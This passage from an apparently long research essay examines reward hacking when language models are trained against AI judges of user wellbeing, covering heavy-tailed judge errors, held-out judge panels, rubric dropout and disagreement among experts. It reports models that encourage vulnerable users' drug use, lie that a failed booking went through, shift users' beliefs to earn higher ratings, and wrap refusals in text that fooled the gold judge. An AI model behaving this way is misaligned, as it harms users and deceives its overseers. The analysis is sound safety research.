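Finally, a gold reward model stays fixed throughout training, but people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the person a state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the AI system's actions change it. The person scores actions by $R_\theta$, so the score for the same action can change when $\theta$ does. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who scores this −100 at first but +100 once he has become a believer. Over three steps, a system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step loses 100 once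 and gains 100 twice, so converting him earns it a net score of 100.

Scoring everything by Bob's original standards would prevent this, but the same rule would make a therapy chatbot keep encouraging any unhealthy thinking its user endorsed at the start. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the target. Each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal choice in many settings. Experiments that use a fixed gold model leave out this problem, so success in them is no evidence that a defense can handle it.

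### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Another assumption concerns the size of the judge's worst errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty still protects a policy when those errors can be enormous. The judge's score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy can be no more useful than the starting policy.

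To see why, suppose the starting policy writes a reply that scores above $t$ with a small probability $q$. A new policy raises that probability to $p = 1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. It gains roughly $t$ points or more on a fraction $1/t$ of its replies, so its average score rises by about a point or more, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence is

$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

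The table shows this calculation for two invented tails. It also includes the Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence but gives more weight to large changes in probability.

| Chance that the starting policy scores above $t$ | Measure | Cost at $t = 100$ | Cost at $t = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | KL | 0.082 | 0.0017 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | KL | 0.94 | 1.00 |
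| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | Rényi, order 2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

If the error is heavy-tailed, the policy can gain its extra point with almost no KL divergence by producing ever rarer and more extreme errors. This doesn't work if the error is light-tailed, because the divergence needed doesn't fall as the errors get rarer. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's utility grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks.

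The alarming result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that one of the models would score extremely highly. Using the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised average reward by only about 0.026.

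In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the tails heavy by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but was much more stable under Rényi penalties. They also tested nonsense strings that earn abnormally high scores from a reward model, so heavy tails can arise without anyone transforming the scores.

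For wellbeing, this is the least troubling of the assumptions. A judge that scores from 0 to 10, or a rubric that gives a fraction between 0 and 1, cannot make an unlimited error, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But their reassuring result also requires the judge's error to be independent of utility, which they think fails in practice. In one of their examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge makes errors (with a variance of 4) only on replies whose utility is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of utility. Even so, selecting for higher scores never brings average utility above 1, because nearly all of the highest scorers are middling replies with large positive errors. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which looks like a slip for 1.) A judge that is erratic mainly about bland, soothing replies would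 have the same weakness.

Capping the score also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards give a stock-trading system no incentive to avoid huge losses. The same problem may apply to harm to users. A conversation that feeds a delusion can be hundreds of times worse than a dull one, but on a scale from 0 to 10 it can lower the policy's score by no more than ten points.

### Which conclusions carry over

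The finding that hacking occurs carries over best to wellbeing because it hardly depends on the analogy. Hacking requires only that the judge rewards something unhelpful and that the model learns to do it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use or theft, and the vulnerable ones rated it highly for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users while treating the others properly. Hacking didn't occur in two of the CHERRL settings, so it isn't inevitable, but a developer who trains against a wellbeing judge should expect it.

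A finding that defense A beats defense B in an artificial experiment carries over to wellbeing only if the reason A won also applies there. The best evidence that rankings transfer comes from Dubois and colleagues, who ranked training methods once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 (0.94 without the models they had not trained themselves). But both rankings were based on which of two answers to a simple instruction a rater prefers. The correlation therefore shows that a simulated rater can replace a human one, but it isn't evidence that the methods raters prefer are also the ones that benefit users most.

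Rankings can also depend on the choice of gold signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold signal. They compared judges that give a verdict immediately with judges that first reason in writing. Policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight settings. But when a different model compared stories from two of those settings, the immediate judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may share the immediate judges' preferences. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

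The size of a gain and the best point to stop training hardly carry over from these experiments to user wellbeing. There is no way to convert a 30% rise in gold score into a change in users' lives. The best stopping point varies even within one experiment. With the same reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and their 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. A developer who copies a number of steps or a KL limit from a published experiment is therefore mostly guessing.

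### Why a failure tells more than a success

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gives a defense a 0.30 chance of working for wellbeing before any test. If it does work, it has a 0.9 chance of passing an artificial test, because the artificial problem is mostly the easier one. If it doesn't, it still has a 0.6 chance of passing, because the test leaves out delayed effects, changing users and systematic errors, which are the likeliest reasons for it to fail on wellbeing. After a pass, the chance that the defense works is

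$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.9}{0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

and after a failure it is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.1}{0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.70 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.03}{0.31} \approx 0.10$$

Passing the artificial experiments multiplies the odds that a defense is useful for wellbeing by 1.5, and failing them divides those odds by 4. The developer should more or less drop a defense that fails, but one that passes is still more likely than not to be useless for wellbeing.

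Two independent passes would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.49, but passes on similar tests would raise it less. A defense that passed one test because nobody's beliefs could change will pass a similar test for the same reason. Researchers also tend to adjust a defense until it succeeds and then publish it, which probably raises the 0.6.

Failures can mislead as well. A defense that relies on asking users a month later how things turned out gets no data in an experiment without users. For that defense, 0.9 is far too high, so a failure would be only weak evidence against it.

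To make a pass more informative, the developer has to make it harder for a useless defense to pass. The table keeps the prior at 0.30 and the chance that a working defense passes at 0.9.

| Chance that a useless defense passes | Chance it works, after a pass | Chance it works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 instead would increase the chance after a pass to only 0.41. A test that includes the missing difficulties could therefore add much more than a bigger experiment of the same kind, which would add little.

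### Evidence from summaries and helpful answers

In experiments with human preferences, the judge learns from what people actually preferred, so its errors are closer to those a wellbeing judge might make than the errors of a judge that imitates another model. Rating summaries still differs from judging wellbeing, because a rater can check a summary against the original post in a minute, and summarizing the post doesn't change it.

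However, raters can't check wellbeing on the spot. They can sometimes check helpfulness that way, since a reader can often tell at once whether an explanation is clear, but nobody can immediately tell whether it was good advice to quit a job. The customers in Liang and colleagues' study rated helpfulness, and their ratings went wrong when the consequences were delayed.

Raters also have their own preferences. Dubois and colleagues' human raters gave the team's small trained model a higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), probably because they liked long answers and ChatGPT had been told to keep its answers short.

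This evidence seems slightly better than a test against a gold model. If a useless defense has a 0.5 chance of passing, a pass raises the probability that the defense is useful from 0.30 to 0.44. Failures deserve more attention than passes. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested did not stop policies from filling their answers with lists, a fault visible in the text, so they are unlikely to do better against a fault that appears only weeks later.

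### Building a test that resembles wellbeing grading

Defenders of artificial tests can fairly reply that only these tests show exactly how a defense fails. In a simulation, the experimenter knows what every user gained or lost, whereas in a trial with people, true benefit can't be observed and a small difference may be due to chance. An artificial test also doesn't have to consist of one reward model imitating another.

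Williams and colleagues show how informative such a test can be. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the defense was working. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, this stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

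Liang and colleagues used their shopping test to evaluate a defense designed for delayed effects. The simulated customer sees a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the chatbot, and the chatbot's claims about the product cannot change that outcome. With this defense, average utility became positive.

A test for wellbeing could combine influenceable ratings with delayed effects. It would need simulated users who each have a problem, some friends, a degree of suggestibility and a hidden benefit function written in ordinary computer code. If a language model scored the benefit instead, the test would again rely on a gold reward model. The training judge should be the one the developer plans to use, and it should see only the transcript, so that the test includes the errors this judge really makes rather than errors built in by the experimenters.

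The simulation would continue for several weeks after each conversation. Suppose a soothing reply raises that night's rating by 2 points but lowers the chance that the user phones a friend from 40% to 25%, and the call would be worth 10 points of benefit a month later. The reply then reduces the user's later benefit by 1.5 points on average, and the transcript doesn't show this loss. Replies should also change the user's standards and reliance on the chatbot, so that the person giving later ratings has changed somewhat.

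Some users should be much more suggestible than others, and the results should cover each group separately, because an average can hide harm to a small group. If a defended policy raises scores by 0.2 points for 98% of users and lowers them by 5 points for the other 2%, the average still rises by about 0.1 points.

Since people disagree about what wellbeing is, the experimenter should repeat the test with several benefit functions. One might measure comfort, another progress on the problem, and another the user's own verdict by their original standards. A defense that performs best under all of them deserves much more trust than one that does so only when comfort has the most weight. The experimenter should also hide some of the functions and some types of user from whoever tunes the defense.

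The test also needs controls. An undefended policy has to hack the judge, or there is nothing to defend against. A policy trained directly on the hidden benefit shows how much improvement is possible. Sham defenses, such as rewording the judge's instructions at random, should fail. The share of shams that pass gives a rough estimate of how often a useless defense passes, which was a guess in the calculation above.

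If such a test cut that chance to 0.3, a pass would raise 0.30 to 0.56. But the shams can reveal only the kinds of failure that the simulation contains. Williams and colleagues argue only that their simulated ratings are plausible for some minority of users. A defense might still pass because language models simulate people too predictably, and no experiment inside the simulation can measure how often that happens.

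## Checking a trained model with judges it was not trained against

A simulation can test a defense before anyone depends on it, but a developer with a real policy has no hidden benefit function to compare it with. The easiest check is then to have other AI models grade the policy. Training adapts the policy to one judge's errors. If other judges make different errors, replies that exploit the training judge's errors should score lower with them.

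### The procedure

The developer sets up a reference panel of a few judges that play no part in training. Panel members should be more capable than the training judge and come from different model families (roughly, from different companies), so that they are less likely to repeat its mistakes. During training, the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, about every 20 steps. Each checkpoint answers the same set of prompts, which should not appear in the training data, and both the training judge and the panel grade the answers. In healthy training, both scores rise. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the panel's score levels off or falls, the policy has probably started to exploit the training judge.

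To evaluate a defense, the developer compares the panel scores of the defended and undefended policies at the same training steps. This can be expensive. Yang and colleagues paid about 20 times as much for their gold judge as for their training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

Developers can still overfit to a panel that is kept out of the reward. A developer who tries 20 versions of a defense and keeps the one with the highest panel score has in effect run best-of-20 sampling against the panel, and that version may have scored highest because of the panel's errors. A second panel used only at the end reduces this problem. The panel's instructions also need testing on cases that weren't used to tune them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its instructions on 15 code directories, where its labels matched human ones 80% of the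 time. On the full set of 54 repositories, they matched only 51.9% of the time.

### Why the trend matters and the size of the gap does not

Leave noise aside and suppose that both judges use the same scale. At any checkpoint, the training judge's average score is $W + B_T$ and the panel's is $W + B_P$, where $W$ is the true benefit and $B_T$ and $B_P$ are the two biases. The gap between them is

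$$(W + B_T) - (W + B_P) = B_T - B_P$$

Subtracting the panel's score from the training judge's score cancels out the true benefit to users. The gap therefore measures how differently the judges err and doesn't show whether users are better off. A strict panel can score a model two points lower than a lenient training judge does from the first training step, without any hacking.

The panel's trend can be informative. Between two checkpoints, the panel's score changes by

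$$\Delta J_P = \Delta W + \Delta B_P$$

If the panel's bias stays constant, its score rises and falls by the same amount as true benefit, however large the bias is. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a falling gold score, rather than a wide gap, as the sign of hacking.

The trend misleads when the panel's bias changes along with the policy. Suppose the panel's score falls from 7.6 to 7.2 during training, which looks like a 0.4-point loss of benefit. If the policy has begun to disagree with users more often, and the panel underrates this by 0.5 points, true benefit has risen by 0.1. The opposite mistake is more worrying. If the policy learns to do something that the training judge and the panel both overrate, both scores rise, the gap between them may not widen, and the graph looks like that of a successful training run.

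### Weak and strong training judges compared

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to find out how much the quality of the training judge matters. Their main policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on medical or science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The panel graded with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference in scores came from the judges.

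Every 25 steps, they calculated an exploitation rate, which is the share of the policy's newly earned rubric points that the whole panel rejects.

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N \, R}{\sum w \, N}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. $R$ is 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

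Suppose a policy has newly earned 3 points for acknowledging what the user feels and 5 points for offering a concrete next step, which is to take a walk. All three panel judges reject the next step because a walk has nothing to do with the user's trouble. The exploitation rate is then 5/8, or about 63%.

| Questions | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
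|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. All these rates are probably underestimates, since a criterion that only two panel judges reject doesn't count. The formula covers only new credits, so a trick that the policy learned 100 steps ago no longer affects the rate. A flat rate of 15–21% therefore means that, even under the strong judge, a steady share of new credits continues to be wrong.

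Mahmoud and colleagues checked the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of about 19% of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

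A judge can agree with the panel on 92% of criteria before training and still wrongly give credit many times during training, because the policy is rewarded for finding the other 8%. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault.

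Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models classify 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. More capable judges may make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, so the judges on a panel may still make similar mistakes.

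The same study offers a warning sign that needs no panel, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten replies to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those replies with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[ \log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric and $o$ is a reply, and the logarithms are averages per token (a token is a short piece of text). If the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.4. A value closer to zero means the policy has come to write such replies without seeing the rubric.

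In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judges, $\Delta$ stalled or reversed partway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. For the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45–1.81%. So the method found good stopping points, but stopping late also lost little in those runs.

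$\Delta$ uses rubric-following replies as the target, which is a problem for wellbeing. If a rubric gives too much credit for validating the user, $\Delta$ will move toward zero as the policy becomes more validating. $\Delta$ can therefore reveal a judge that misapplies the rubric, but not flaws in the rubric itself.

### A better judge cannot repair the rubric

A panel that grades with the training rubric has the same limitation. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore showed the three panel models pairs of medical answers without the rubric, one from the starting model and one from the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel had preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but it preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it.

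On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. The rubrics probably encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded what an answer should contain and only 8.6% concerned errors or faults to avoid. The study doesn't establish that this imbalance caused the decline.

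The rubric-free judges were not neutral either. They worked without the training rubric, but their instructions told them to penalize padding and count false claims, both of which long answers tend to contain. Other instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the starting model. Still, the result shows that the same three models can reverse their verdict when asked a different question.

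A wellbeing rubric could easily have the same imbalance. It is simple to list what a supportive reply should contain, such as an acknowledgment of the user's feelings, and much harder to list the ways a reply might leave someone worse off.

### Rubric dropout as a worked case

Yang and colleagues used held-out grading to evaluate their method of dropping random rubric criteria during training. They trained Qwen models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using no dropout, about 30% dropout or about 50%. In each step, GPT-4o-mini graded all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the full rubrics to grade the medical models' answers on HealthBench-Hard and the science models' answers on ResearchQA. The table gives its average scores over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had set in.

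| Policy size (parameters) | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the gold score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the smallest medical model at 50% dropout, where the gold score stayed the same but the gap between the two judges widened from 50.0 to 52.5 points. The size of the gap is a poor measure because it can change when the gold score doesn't. The largest medical model also did worse with 60% dropout (27.7) than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything a good answer needs.

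Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. By step 600, the largest science model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. For the largest medical model, the peaks were nearly the same, at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50%, so a developer who could watch the gold score and stop at the peak would hardly need dropout there. Dropout is more useful to developers who can't tell when to stop, which includes anyone training for wellbeing.

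The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. One run averaged 26.2, which accounts for the largest medical gain in the paper, and the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the undefended model's 23.2. Nearly every other setting has only one run. The science results all favor the defense, mostly by larger margins, so I wouldn't dismiss it, but a three-point gain from a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

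Yang and colleagues caution that their comparisons would still hold if the gold judge had a constant bias, but not if its bias depended on what the policy writes. Dropout changes what the policy writes. Late in training, the undefended science model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, while the defended models' answers stayed more varied. If the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores templated answers lower than a reader would, part of the measured gain comes from that bias.

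To guard against this, they looked at individual criteria and found that the gains were concentrated in those that require substance. For the largest medical model, 50% dropout raised the share of context-awareness criteria that the gold judge accepted from 31.3% to 44.0%, but the share for communication criteria rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%. Communication is the category closest to the tone of a supportive conversation, so dropout may not help as much with a wellbeing rubric.

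### Policies that deceived the gold judge as well

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which held-out grading failed badly. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored replies from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges scored replies immediately, and others first reasoned in writing. The researchers then trained policies against each judge.

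The judges that scored without reasoning first produced the familiar pattern in which the training score climbed, usually to the maximum, while the gold score eventually collapsed. Larger judges of this kind generally only delayed the collapse. With the larger reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer checking whether the two scores diverged would therefore have reported a success.

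Liu and colleagues then read the replies. Their most successful policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to decline requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into treating it as the correct response. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. When one user asked which habits a person should change to become successful, the gold judge gave 9 out of 9 to a reply that contained no advice.

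The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

Both deceived judges are OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show that a panel from several companies would have failed. The policies that started from two Qwen models also did less well on the benchmark. The study suggests that the exploit carried over from the training judge to the gold judge because the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the resulting policies fooled only their training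 judge. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement), so agreement figures would not have revealed the difference.

A developer should therefore avoid training the judge on the output of any panel member. This is hard because companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a judge may have learned from a panel member before the developer downloaded it. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the gold judge among the field's open problems.

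### An error that every judge shares

A policy can fool a whole panel without any deliberate-looking trick if, as with ensembles, all the judges overrate the same thing. In conversations about wellbeing, the obvious candidate is warm, validating, therapeutic language.

Evaluators often ask for such language directly. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) has a judge check, among other things, whether a reply acknowledges feelings and conveys warmth and support. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) define empathy as the degree of warmth, validation and concern that a response expresses. They also found that model judges scored replies more generously than psychiatric experts did. These criteria are reasonable, but a policy can meet them with stock phrases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimizer found that a judge gave weight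 to certain keywords, and changed a model's instructions so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of them. The scores rose although the boilerplate added nothing. "That sounds really hard" and "your feelings are valid" could serve the same purpose in a supportive chat.

A panel would expose this if its members differed in how much they reward such phrases. Evidence from other tasks suggests that judges from different model families often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less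 than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with downloadable weights were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models reduces shared error but leaves much of it. Neither study measured shared errors in judging wellbeing. These could well be larger, since companies train their models to be pleasant to talk to and there is no answer key for correcting judgments of wellbeing.

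Asking ordinary readers may not help much either. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people compared pairs of supportive conversations, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with a language model's empathy scores. The paper treats this as support for using models as evaluators. The correlation is good evidence that models can predict which conversations people like, but users also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so what people like may not be what is good for them.

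In the earlier invented example, the training judge gives the undefended policy 8.7 and the defended one 8.1. A panel might reverse the order, giving the undefended policy 7.6 and the defended one 7.9. At least two different patterns of individual judges' scores could produce this reversal, so it may be weaker evidence that the defense works than it appears.

| Policy (invented figures) | Panel's score | True benefit | Panel's bias |
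|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Defended, if the defense works | 7.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Defended, if the defense does harm | 7.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

In the harmful case, the defense makes the policy less flattering, but the policy now relies on therapeutic phrases that the panel overrates. Adding more judges with the same bias would not change any number in the table.

### Checks that can find a shared error

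The most useful additions to a panel change the question, the text or the information, rather than just the model that answers.

Changing the question put to the judges takes little effort. A developer can show the panel two conversations with the same user, without the training rubric, and ask after which one the user is more likely to have dealt with the problem a month later. The panel should also say what harm each conversation might do, since rubrics tend to leave harms out. The reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found shows how much this can reveal. Changing the question will not help if the new one also invites the judges to reward warmth.

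People should also read the conversations, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered their exploit. Random samples are a start, but the replies to read first are those that the training reward scored above the starting model's, because any exploit that training has taught is likely to be among them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also keeps its strongest judge out of training, measures hacking separately in this group. In wellbeing conversations, a single hacked reply may look kind and sensible. The fault may be visible only when a reader compares 50 replies and sees that people with quite different troubles received the same comfort.

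Rewording the replies can show how much of a score depends on style. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rephrasing removed 43% of a policy's reward gain from a model that graded steps of reasoning. For wellbeing, a separate model could restate each reply in plain words while keeping its advice. If the defended policy leads before the rewording but not after, its lead came from the wording. That wouldn't prove hacking, because a kind tone can do some good in itself.

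Judges can also differ in how they produce a score. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in mathematical answers up to 77.9% of the time, while judges that only classify answers stayed robust. Liu and colleagues' policies easily exploited judges that scored without reasoning, so neither type is safe to train against. If a panel includes both types, an exploit at least has to fool both.

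Judges differ most when one has information that the others lack. For example, a judge that also reads the following month's conversations can check whether the same problem keeps coming back.

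## Using clinicians, other experts and users as the reference

People have information that no panel of AI judges has. A clinician has watched many patients get better or worse, and a user knows what happened after the chat ended. Developers therefore often use human ratings as the reference for checking their AI judges. But each group of raters misses something, and training can make a policy's faults harder for people to notice, as well as for AI judges.

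### What each group can see

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has stopped answering her sister's calls, and the chatbot supports her decision. A clinician who reads the transcript can judge the chatbot by professional standards, such as whether it asked if she was safe and whether it missed signs of depression or mania. But the clinician doesn't know whether the sister has been stealing from her or is her last close friend.

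The user does know, but after an hour with the chatbot she may have adopted its view of her sister. A crowd worker, who is paid to rate text online, has neither the clinician's training nor the user's knowledge and can judge only how the conversation reads to a stranger.

Clinicians are therefore most useful for judging harms that a trained reader can recognize in a transcript, and users for reporting facts about their own lives. A conversation can sway a user's answer to "Did this help?" more easily than their answer to "Have you spoken to your sister since?" Crowd workers can check whether a reply is clear and kind, and their judgments mostly predict whether other people will like the reply.

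### How often experts agree

The physicians who graded answers for HealthBench often disagreed. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an answer met one criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who accepted answers at random, at the overall rate of 77%, would disagree about 35% of the time.

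Differences in how lenient physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so a few unusually strict graders did not cause the disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or was noise. The odds of disagreement were multiplied by about 2.5 when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it could matter more for wellbeing, since a transcript nearly always leaves out most of the user's life.

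Clinicians also disagree about conversations closer to wellbeing. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. They found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

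OpenAI's automated tests also showed large gains. For emotional reliance, compliance with the company's standards rose from 50% to 97%. But those tests compared the update with the previous GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so we can't use the two sets of results to tell how well the automated grader agrees with the clinicians. The clinicians also belonged to a network whose members had written ideal responses for OpenAI, so their ratings may partly measure how well the model follows standards that they or their colleagues helped to set.

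Experts agree more when one reply contains a deliberate fault. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test of reward models built from 118 counseling cases, each with six sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. It pairs the counselor's original reply with a model's reply that contains a subtle fault, such as judging the client or weakening the client's hope. Three licensed practitioners judged 200 of these pairs and chose the original reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

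The best reward model chose the original in 86.5% of pairs, about as often as the least accurate practitioner. It picked the original from among five replies only 67.0% of the time, and the best result by any model was 73.4%. In this harder test, the most difficult faulty replies for models included those likely to leave the client with more problems or less motivation. Models did better with obvious misconduct, such as belittling the client. A policy trained against such a judge could therefore learn to avoid obvious misconduct more easily than it learns to counsel well.

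Disagreement among experts limits how accurate any judge can appear. Suppose each expert independently gives the right verdict 85% of the time. Two experts will then agree about 75% of the time, and even a perfect judge will agree with a single expert only 85% of the time. A developer who sees 85% agreement cannot tell whether the remaining 15% is the judge's error or the expert's.

Expert error also makes differences between policies look smaller. If experts misjudge 15% of harmful replies and 15% of harmless ones, a real fall in harmful replies from 20% to 10% will look like a fall from 29% to 22%. Majority votes help when the errors are independent, since the majority of three such experts would be right about 94% of the time, but they don't correct an error that the whole profession shares. If clinicians routinely give credit for suggesting therapy, a policy can learn to end every conversation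 with that suggestion, whether or not the user needs it.

### What raters with advice-giving jobs preferred

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked 210 people in two studies to rate everyday advice. They call the raters experts but acknowledge that the word may not strictly apply. The raters were online workers who reported jobs such as teacher, human resources worker, personal trainer or therapist.

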